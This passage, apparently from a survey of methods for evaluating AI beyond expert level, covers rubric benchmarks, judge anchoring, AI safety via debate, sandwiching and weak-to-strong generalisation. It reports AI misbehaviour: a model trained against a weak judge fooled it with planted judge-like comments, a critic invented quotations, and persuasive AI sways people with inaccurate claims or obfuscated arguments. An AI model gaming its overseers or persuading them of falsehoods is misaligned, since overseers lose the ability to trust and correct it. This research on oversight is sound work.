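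It is less clear what the models were better at. The doctors may have left out points that seemed obvious to them but that another doctor had put on the list, so a score of 43.7 does not mean they were wrong more than half the time. Long answers can have an advantage here, and *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the benchmark adjusts its scores for length. OpenAI's doctors also develop criteria by reviewing models' answers, so the lists could favour points that models tend to include.

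Comparing answers directly avoids the problem of what is on the list. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes a comparison of 3,500 responses, in which a separate panel of doctors judged answers from doctors and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the doctors on qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and found fewer failures, such as missed warning signs, in its answers. This supports the HealthBench Professional result, but OpenAI built both the model and the evaluation, and did not state in the announcement whether the panel knew which answers came from a model.

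Criteria can also miss false statements. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of 230 financial tasks by NashNova Research, first scored 18 AI agents against criteria for each question, then checked their individual claims against the agents' records and outside evidence. The check lowered the top-scoring agent's score by 7.58 points and moved it to fourth place. AI had drafted the criteria, and experts might write better ones, but no list can cover every false claim an answer might contain. Checking claims separately also makes part of the score independent of anyone's opinion of the answer.

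Experts may not be able to write down everything they value. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) adapted a small language model to predict how nine experts would score business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information made the predictions worse for seven of the nine. The experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, and the adaptation method may have made poor use of these descriptions. The result still suggests that grading by a list of criteria can favour different answers than an expert's overall judgement does.

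### Two measures of research work

A grading scale can measure work above expert level only if experts score below the top of it. Epoch AI, a research group, grades models on its own work by the standard it expects of its staff. Its October 2026 round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks.

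*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to have people grade the work.

A score of 100% on this scale means that the work is good enough for a member of staff, so a model that did much better work than Epoch's researchers would score the same as one that just met their standard. This limit does not matter while every model falls short, and the test is useful for the practical question of replacing staff. Measuring progress beyond staff level would require a different scale.

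*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models and human experts choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The participant, either a model or an expert, describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the participant decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. A scoring program then tests the final result on data the participant has not seen, so no expert has to approve of the experiments.

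The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If an expert reaches a certain score in 20 hours and a model reaches it in 10, the multiplier is 2. A multiplier of 1 is expert level, and the scale continues above it. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so the baseline is higher than a typical expert's performance. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

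A direct comparison also has a ceiling, because once a model passes the expert's best score, the multiplier depends on how quickly it got there, not on how much further it went. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with another strong model, Opus 5.0, and convert the result to the expert scale. They also report how good each final result was, regardless of computing time.

Scoring results instead of methods can give credit to a system whose methods experts would criticise. The strongest human participants measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments this way, and an expert grading its method would reasonably mark it down. Its estimated multiplier was still about 1.7, though with an interval of 0.76 to 3.81 it may have been worse than the experts. A system that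 departed from expert practice by choosing experiments at random would waste its computing time and score badly.

The method needs tasks with a fast and trustworthy score, which much research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the scoring method available, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model compares with experts under the same conditions. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly did not pick better questions.

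When a choice has no quick result to score, evaluators often return to measuring agreement with experts. TASTE, which Anthropic introduced in August 2026, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model scores a point each time it prefers the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would match these preferences 77% of the time, and Fable 5 matched 60%. As with any agreement score, the low figure could mean that the model judges poorly or that it sometimes judges better than the experts. Following up the proposals to see which research succeeded could distinguish the two, but would take far more resources.

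### Keeping the system's answer from swaying the judge

Judges may also favour a system's answer because they saw it before forming their own view, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Nagendran and colleagues tested how much this affects doctors by asking 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for patients described on a screen. For each patient, the doctors saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, or a dose from the AI Clinician, the sepsis system described earlier, with or without an explanation.

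When the doctors saw the AI's dose, their fluid prescriptions differed from the unaided ones by an average of 90 millilitres an hour. When they saw other doctors' doses, the average difference was 70, which was not statistically significant. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show how far the prescriptions moved towards the AI's dose. The most natural explanation is that they did move towards it, since the dose was the only information added.

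Choosing sceptical or senior judges may not prevent the AI from swaying them. Neither the doctors' attitude to AI nor their years of experience was clearly linked to how closely they followed its doses. Asking judges about the AI's influence is no safeguard either, because how useful doctors said they found the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. Adding an explanation did not make the AI's dose more influential, but the explanations were simple lists of the measurements that had mattered most, and a fluent argument might persuade more people.

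Anchoring can make a system look better in two ways. If an expert sees the system's answer before writing their own for comparison, the two answers will differ less often, and some of the system's mistakes will be hidden. If a judge sees and grades only the system's answer, the judge may accept a dose that seems reasonable but that no doctor would have chosen unaided. The expert who supplies the competing answer should therefore work without seeing the system's output, and a judge who grades a single answer should first write down their own.

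In a blind comparison, the judge sees both answers together, so neither has the advantage of being the only suggestion. But blinding is hard to do well. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from file names but left the content unchanged, and the writing could still reveal which model produced some answers. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An evaluator could ask judges to guess which answer came from the system, and treat their preferences with caution if the judges are right much more than half the time.

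The order of the answers also needs to be random. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined a pilot test in which three experts had compared 250 pairs of designs. The preferred design came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always chose the first one would have seemed to have almost perfect taste. A clue in the file names would have given the right answer 91.2% of the time. Even with random positions, all five AI models tested matched every expert preference in the craft categories, because those pairs were too easy to show any difference between the models.

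Having judges answer first has a drawback too, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it against a better one. Planted departures help because they expose judges to the same pressures. Suppose judges write an answer, then see another and may change their minds. If they switch to the system's answer in 40% of its departures but to a planted answer in only 8%, anchoring alone cannot explain the difference, because judges received both kinds of answer as suggestions. The judges must find something convincing in the system's departures that random ones lack. It may be a real improvement or a persuasive mistake, and judges who can't tell which need either help with the reasoning or evidence from outside their own judgement.

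## Debate as a way to judge answers beyond the judge's own ability

A judge who can't tell an improvement from a persuasive mistake may still be able to follow an argument about which it is. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a human, who may know much less than either, picks the winner. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the use of methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they can't reliably judge unaided.

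### How a debate works

Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who heard no more would pick Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best choice. The debaters narrow the dispute to one point that the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't have to weigh everything about the two places.

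The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater with a false claim must defend every part of it, while the opponent only has to expose one bad step. If the assumption holds, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether it holds for a given kind of question and judge.

Debate could let a judge credit a system for a beneficial disagreement that every expert would have missed. Suppose a system reports a tumour where a radiologist saw a harmless shadow. The system argues for the tumour, and a second copy of it argues for the radiologist's reading. The system gets credit for winning the argument rather than for matching the radiologist. A system that improves on expert judgment should win most of its debates, and one that deviates arbitrarily should lose most of them. Debate would not catch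 a mistake that the system and the radiologist share, because they would have no disagreement to argue over.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

A novice can't tell whether a move by a superhuman Go program is good. But a copy of the program can show the best reply, the original can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score.

Counting prime numbers works in a similar way. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, one more than there really are. She has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

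In theory, a judge who can do only quick calculations could use debates between perfect players to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate, an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. These results assume perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes in the final check.

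Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Neither player could show the judge a false pixel, which favoured the honest one.

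### Judges who cannot see the evidence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate in ordinary language. Two AI debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not see the story, but a tool showed them which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The known answers came from people who had read the story, and the researchers kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

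Human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 88% after a debate, and 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. AI judges were right 48% of the time unaided, 76% after a debate, and 54% with the single adviser.

Part of this gain probably came from judges learning what was in the story. A system that surpasses experts may have no hidden text to quote and may instead reason better than they do. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks such as mathematics and logic, in which AI judges saw the same material as the debaters. The known answers came from existing question sets. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks, but where nothing was hidden, it gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

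The same study let the AI choose which answer to defend, as a system under evaluation would. When the AI argued alone, it convinced the judge as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers.

### Newer tests with nothing hidden

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers wrote the statements, decided which was correct, and made sure that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser.

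| Judges | Before | After one adviser | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, adviser group | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| People, debate group | 41.3% | – | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, adviser test | 84.4% | 76.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate test | 85.3% | – | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | – | 90.4% |

The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant but makes debate look more helpful than it was. The debate group started below 50%, so a debate that only made judges guess at random would also have raised its score. With roughly 90 judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. However, in the study's other human groups, between 54% and 63% of judges were right after a debate, so a modest benefit is likely.

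*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Program tests and hidden solutions showed whether the judge was right. The judge's score averaged how well it identified correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 14 to 16 points higher with the critic than with a single adviser. In the other two, the critic made almost no difference.

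The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. One of the successful judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while its debater solved 62.5%, so debate can help even when the gap in ability is large. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument gave no measurable improvement.

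Debate may not be the best format for every judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better when two systems worked through their disagreement together than when they debated it, while stronger judges did about 3% better with debate.

### Training systems to win debates

The debaters in those tests had not been trained at length to persuade a particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve hard mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. They used reference answers only to measure accuracy.

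Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained tricks such as comments made to look like the judge's. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. It reached 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers.

The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, so it had helped to train a system better than itself. This is encouraging for debate, although the version without a critic also passed the judge's level before it declined. Success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often invented quotations and the judge believed them.

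### What known answers can establish

All these experiments compare the judge's verdict with an answer that somebody already had, because otherwise the researchers could not tell whether the better argument had won. As a result, they have tested debaters who knew more than the judge, but none who knew more than everyone. Any claim that debate works above expert level is therefore an inference from its success at lower levels.

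The inference is plausible if the judge's position is similar in both cases. A radiologist facing a tumour sign that no radiologist recognises has seen the scan and has a trained opinion about it, which makes them quite different from a reader who hasn't seen the story. The people in Carro and colleagues' study who started with false beliefs are a closer match, and the benefit was much smaller for them. A more direct test would have experts judge debates about old cases in which other experts had agreed on a diagnosis that a biopsy later proved wrong. The judges would not know the biopsy results.

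### Does skill at persuasion favour the truth?

Debate would be of little use if judges simply chose the more persuasive side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that measured how persuasive AI is. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, whom the researchers paid to prepare.

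The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. In another experiment, it raised much more money for charity than professional canvassers did. The effects on opinion faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

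The policy proposals had no known correct answers, so the study could not test whether correct positions tend to win, but it did measure the accuracy of individual claims. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. This evidence suggests that persuasive skill helps whoever has more of it, whether or not what they argue is true.

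When Khan and colleagues made a lone adviser more persuasive, with nobody there to contradict it, judges became less accurate. When they made both debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer benefited more from the change. The judges could also rely on verified quotations.

An opposing debater may not be enough to stop rhetorical tricks from swaying a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

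This may overstate the danger, because the other side's statements were left unchanged, so that side could not call out the trick. The researchers also kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge. Readers who noticed which side was using a trick chose that side less often (48% versus 63%), which suggests that a good opponent could undo some of the effect. But a system trained to win might find more effective tricks than these.

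Persuasive systems can be accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's claims passed a threshold for accuracy. But true claims can support a false conclusion if the speaker leaves out facts that count against it. An opponent who knows what is missing can supply it, provided the judge has time to consider the reply.

### Flaws that neither side can find

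Even an honest and equally skilled opponent may be unable to refute a false argument. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible divisors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual divisor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but finding a divisor would take far too much computing. He knows that one of Alice's claims about the ranges is false but cannot say which.

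This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. In this example, Bob could win by showing the judge his test, but a long argument about medicine or economics may have no such shortcut. It would not help for the judge to reject every argument Bob doubts, because Alice would then lose even when she was right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. If she makes 1,000 claims and he gives each an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 37%. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't exploit his uncertainty.

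An honest argument with 1,000 essential steps would raise the same doubt. The guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the estimates, and nobody knows how much expert reasoning meets this condition.

Irving and colleagues raise two further problems. First, a debate follows one line of argument, but a diagnosis may depend on ten weak signs taken together. They suggest that a debater summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, but the judge must still be able to weigh probabilities. Second, judges may refuse to give up a false belief, however good the argument against it. One suggested remedy is to use several judges, although a vote still keeps any mistake that most of them share. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3%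 after it.

### When an eloquent arbitrary deviator wins

The three imagined systems show how good the judges have to be. Suppose again that the expert is right on 90% of cases and that every disagreement goes to a debate. The table gives each system's debate wins minus its losses per 1,000 cases. The first column of results uses the accuracy of the human judges in the hidden-story experiment, and the second uses the accuracy of the people who judged debates about science and technology. In the last row, rhetorical skill raises the deviator's chance of winning any debate by 8.6 percentage points.

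| System | Judges pick the true side 88% of the time | Judges pick it 57.6% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Improver | +33 | +7 |
| Imitator | −6 | −1 |
| Arbitrary deviator | −71 | −14 |
| Eloquent arbitrary deviator | −51 | +6 |

With good judges, eloquence barely helps. With poor ones, the eloquent deviator appears to beat the expert and almost ties with the improver, although it is wrong in nine out of ten disagreements. In general, it beats the expert if:

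rhetorical advantage > 0.8 × (judges' accuracy − 50%)

It needs an advantage of about 30 points against the better judges and only 6 against the weaker ones.

An evaluator can reduce the advantage by having the same model argue both sides under the same word limit and by varying who speaks first. Asking the human expert to defend the original answer would be a mistake because AI now easily out-argues people. Even when the debaters are equal, the deviator could win with a false answer if false answers are easier to defend than true ones, for instance because their flaws are hard to find.

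The planted departures used to check judges in blind comparisons can also reveal this if the system has to defend them in debates and wins nearly as often as it does when defending its own answers.

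## Tests in which a weaker supervisor stands in for the expert

Researchers can test other methods of supervision the way they test debate. They pair a system with a supervisor who knows less than it does, on a task for which someone else has the answers, and measure how much of the system's ability the supervisor manages to use.

### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, called one version of this "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Researchers choose a task on which the model could outperform the non-experts but which the experts can still check. The non-experts supervise the model without the experts' help, and the experts only score the result at the end. For example, people who can't program might try to train a model to write short functions as well as one trained by software engineers.

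A commenter on Cotra's post compared the problem to drafting a contract when the business owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what the business needs. The commenter expected an owner with legal training to produce a much better contract, and noted that people have faced such problems for centuries without finding a good solution. The likely failure is that a model learns to produce work its supervisors like, whether or not the work is good. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for, but thought that attempting sandwiching could lead to the ideas needed to solve it. The objection is a reason to expect poor results from sandwiching, but the results should still be trustworthy because the experts' scores should expose work that only looks good to non-experts.

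Sandwiching uses expert judgement as the reference standard, so it can test a method of supervision but not whether a system has surpassed the experts. For the same reason, it works best on tasks that experts almost always get right.

### People working with an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The second, from QuALITY, concerned stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question. They could consult a chat assistant freely, knowing it might be wrong. Existing answer keys took the place of the experts.

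| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, answers combined by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimated upper level for people | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On the exam questions, the people and the assistant each scored about 57% alone. If people had picked at random whenever the two disagreed, their score would have stayed the same. They reached 75%, so they must have recognised many of the assistant's good answers or prompted it to give better ones. Participants reported doing both. Some restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. Others asked for quotations from the story, which they could check. Participants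 learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic.

The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had scored far above the rest without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the story questions). This was reasonable because sandwiching requires supervisors who know less than the model, but it removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

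Participants saw the right answer after each question, which the supervisors of a superhuman system would not. This feedback probably taught them little, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the test. Their overconfidence was a bigger concern. When the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right on only 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

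### Replacing the people with a small model

Experiments with people are slow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model so that they could repeat the test with many supervisors and tasks.

They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with good supervision. They called this copy's score the ceiling. If the student outperforms its supervisor, weak-to-strong generalisation has occurred. The score is the share of the gap that the student closes:

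performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, the student on 78% and the ceiling model on 90%. The student has recovered (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1.

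The three imagined systems can take the student's place. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the imitator copies every label the supervisor would give. The improver gets 10% of the questions the supervisor answers correctly wrong and repeats 40% of the supervisor's mistakes. The arbitrary deviator copies the supervisor but flips 30% of the answers at random.

| Student | Agreement with supervisor | Accuracy | Performance gap recovered |
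|---|---|---|---|
| Improver | 70% | 78% | 0.6 |
| Imitator | 100% | 60% | 0 |
| Arbitrary deviator | 70% | 54% | −0.2 |

The measure ranks them correctly only because the researchers have the correct answers. Agreement with the supervisor again puts the imitator first and leaves the other two tied.

### Results on language, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best first move. The last task was to train a reward model, which predicts which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots.

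| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | An added term that lets the student trust its own answers |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Reward models | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training on the text of the responses, without the preferences |

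Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but they recovered the smallest share of the performance gap in reward modelling. This is a reason for caution, because judging open-ended responses is closer than answering yes-or-no questions to what human supervisors of advanced AI would have to do. The "correct" answers in reward modelling were also human preferences, so even a perfect score would have meant predicting people's judgements well, not improving on them.

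In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap with a given supervisor. Training in steps worked better, with a small model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next, up to the largest model. The same method gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward models.

A score can be positive even if the supervisor taught the student nothing, because the formula compares the student with its supervisor, not with what the student could already do. Some chess students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did with no puzzle training. For the largest language models, a few examples in the prompt often worked about as well as training. Burns and colleagues expected a weak supervisor only to bring out skills a strong model already had, not to teach it new ones, but these comparisons suggest that some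 of those skills were easy to bring out.

### When the student copies its supervisor's mistakes

Training rewards the student for matching the supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would copy the supervisor exactly and recover none of the gap. Agreement between the two therefore helps explain why a student falls short.

Burns and colleagues found that, after ordinary training, students' agreement with their supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. As with expert agreement, this can happen only if the students copy errors as well as correct answers.

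When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, which would be missing in the situation the experiment is meant to represent.

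Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models are hard for models to learn from limited data. This is encouraging only if human errors are also hard for future systems to learn. But systems trained on huge amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say.

In one experiment, researchers kept the supervisor's error rate the same but changed which answers were wrong. Students could become much more accurate than the labels when the errors were random, but they quickly picked up the errors when the labels were wrong on the longest questions, because that pattern is easy to learn.

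In the second experiment, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every question, presented as the asker's opinion, so the student only had to repeat it. The average gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. This is an extreme case, but it suggests that the main results could largely disappear if a student could easily predict its supervisor.

### Letting the student trust its own answers

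To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. It rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the supervisor disagrees. On a yes-or-no question, this is equivalent to training the student towards a mixture of the two answers:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no")

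The weight α, which sets how much the student's own answer counts towards its training target, starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and a large student leans towards "no", ordinary training would push the student towards 0.8. With α at 0.75 and the student's "no" counted as 0, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training strengthens the student's "no".

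With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's agreement with its supervisor was lower than its accuracy, which means, by the identity given earlier for agreement scores, that it repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

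The method works if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. The improver in the table is right in four out of five of its disagreements, so trusting it makes sense. A student only slightly better than its supervisor is right less often when they disagree, and training with the added term did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students.

The formula does not use the correct answer, so if the supervisor in the example was right to say "yes", the same calculation strengthens the student's mistake. Even a supervisor who was certain could raise the target only to 0.25, so the supervisor's label can no longer override the student's answer on that question. A model that had learned a common medical error in pretraining might be confidently wrong in this way, and training would make it more confident in the error. Its lower agreement with the supervisor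 would then look like progress, even though the model was becoming less accurate.

The term also relies on a guess about how often the answer is "yes". Burns and colleagues had balanced their questions between "yes" and "no", so they set the threshold to count exactly half of the student's answers in each batch as "yes". That would be wrong for breast screening, where almost all women are healthy. For unbalanced questions, they recommend estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions, but then any bias in how often the supervisor predicts "yes" would carry over to the threshold.

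Later work gives the method some support. The research group EleutherAI found consistent weak-to-strong generalisation on 21 language datasets. Of the training changes it tried, only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of consistently helping. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model can answer a question correctly. A classifier trained on one set of science questions worked to some degree on other subjects and on harder questions. Such a classifier guards against confident error more directly, provided it can distinguish questions the model can answer from those it is merely confident about, even when no supervisor can answer them.

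### Harder questions, larger gaps and shared mistakes

A supervisor's labels tend to be most reliable on easy questions, but a system that surpasses experts is most valuable on hard ones, so it matters whether training on easy questions also improves answers to hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

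*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found a similar limit in newer language models. Training on easier questions did not consistently help with harder ones, and the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Earlier studies had reached more optimistic conclusions. One set of mathematics problems was a partial exception, and only for one of the two model families tested. An average score can therefore hide a failure on the questions that matter most, and evaluators should report the gap recovered separately for hard questions.

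The size of the gap between supervisor and student also matters, though results are mixed. Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on Burns and colleagues' language tasks, but less of it in chess. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which used a different training method, found larger improvements when the two models were closer in size, but also when the student was larger. Its models had at most 7 billion parameters, likely far fewer than the best current systems, so it is weak evidence about supervisors who are far less capable than the systems they supervise.

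Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. They then trained 12 pairs of models, each with a weaker supervisor and a stronger student, on 15 tasks. Students gained less when their mistakes resembled the supervisor's (correlation −0.85). Much of this was due to differences in accuracy, since a student has more to gain when it is much better than its supervisor. Controlling for those differences weakened the correlation to −0.35.

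Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make increasingly similar mistakes. If this continues, using one strong model to supervise the next will correct fewer errors. Their results suggest that the ceiling in the formula is not a true maximum, because a supervisor may know things that the student doesn't, and a student that combined the supervisor's knowledge with its own could score above 1.

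Theoretical work helps to explain when a student can surpass its supervisor. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved for simplified models that a student can learn a task's easy features from its supervisor and rely on its own pretraining for hard features that the supervisor can't represent. If the pretraining doesn't cover those hard features, there is reason to doubt that the student will surpass its supervisor.

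*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine its usefulness, because a student may learn some of its errors and filter out others. The paper constructs two situations that differ only in the correct answers, with every supervisor and student answering the same way in both. For one supervisor, the mean squared error is 11.25 in the first situation and 3.25 in the second, while its student's is 8.25 and 4.25. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore helps in the first situation and hurts in the second, and it is impossible to tell which applies without data that includes correct answers.

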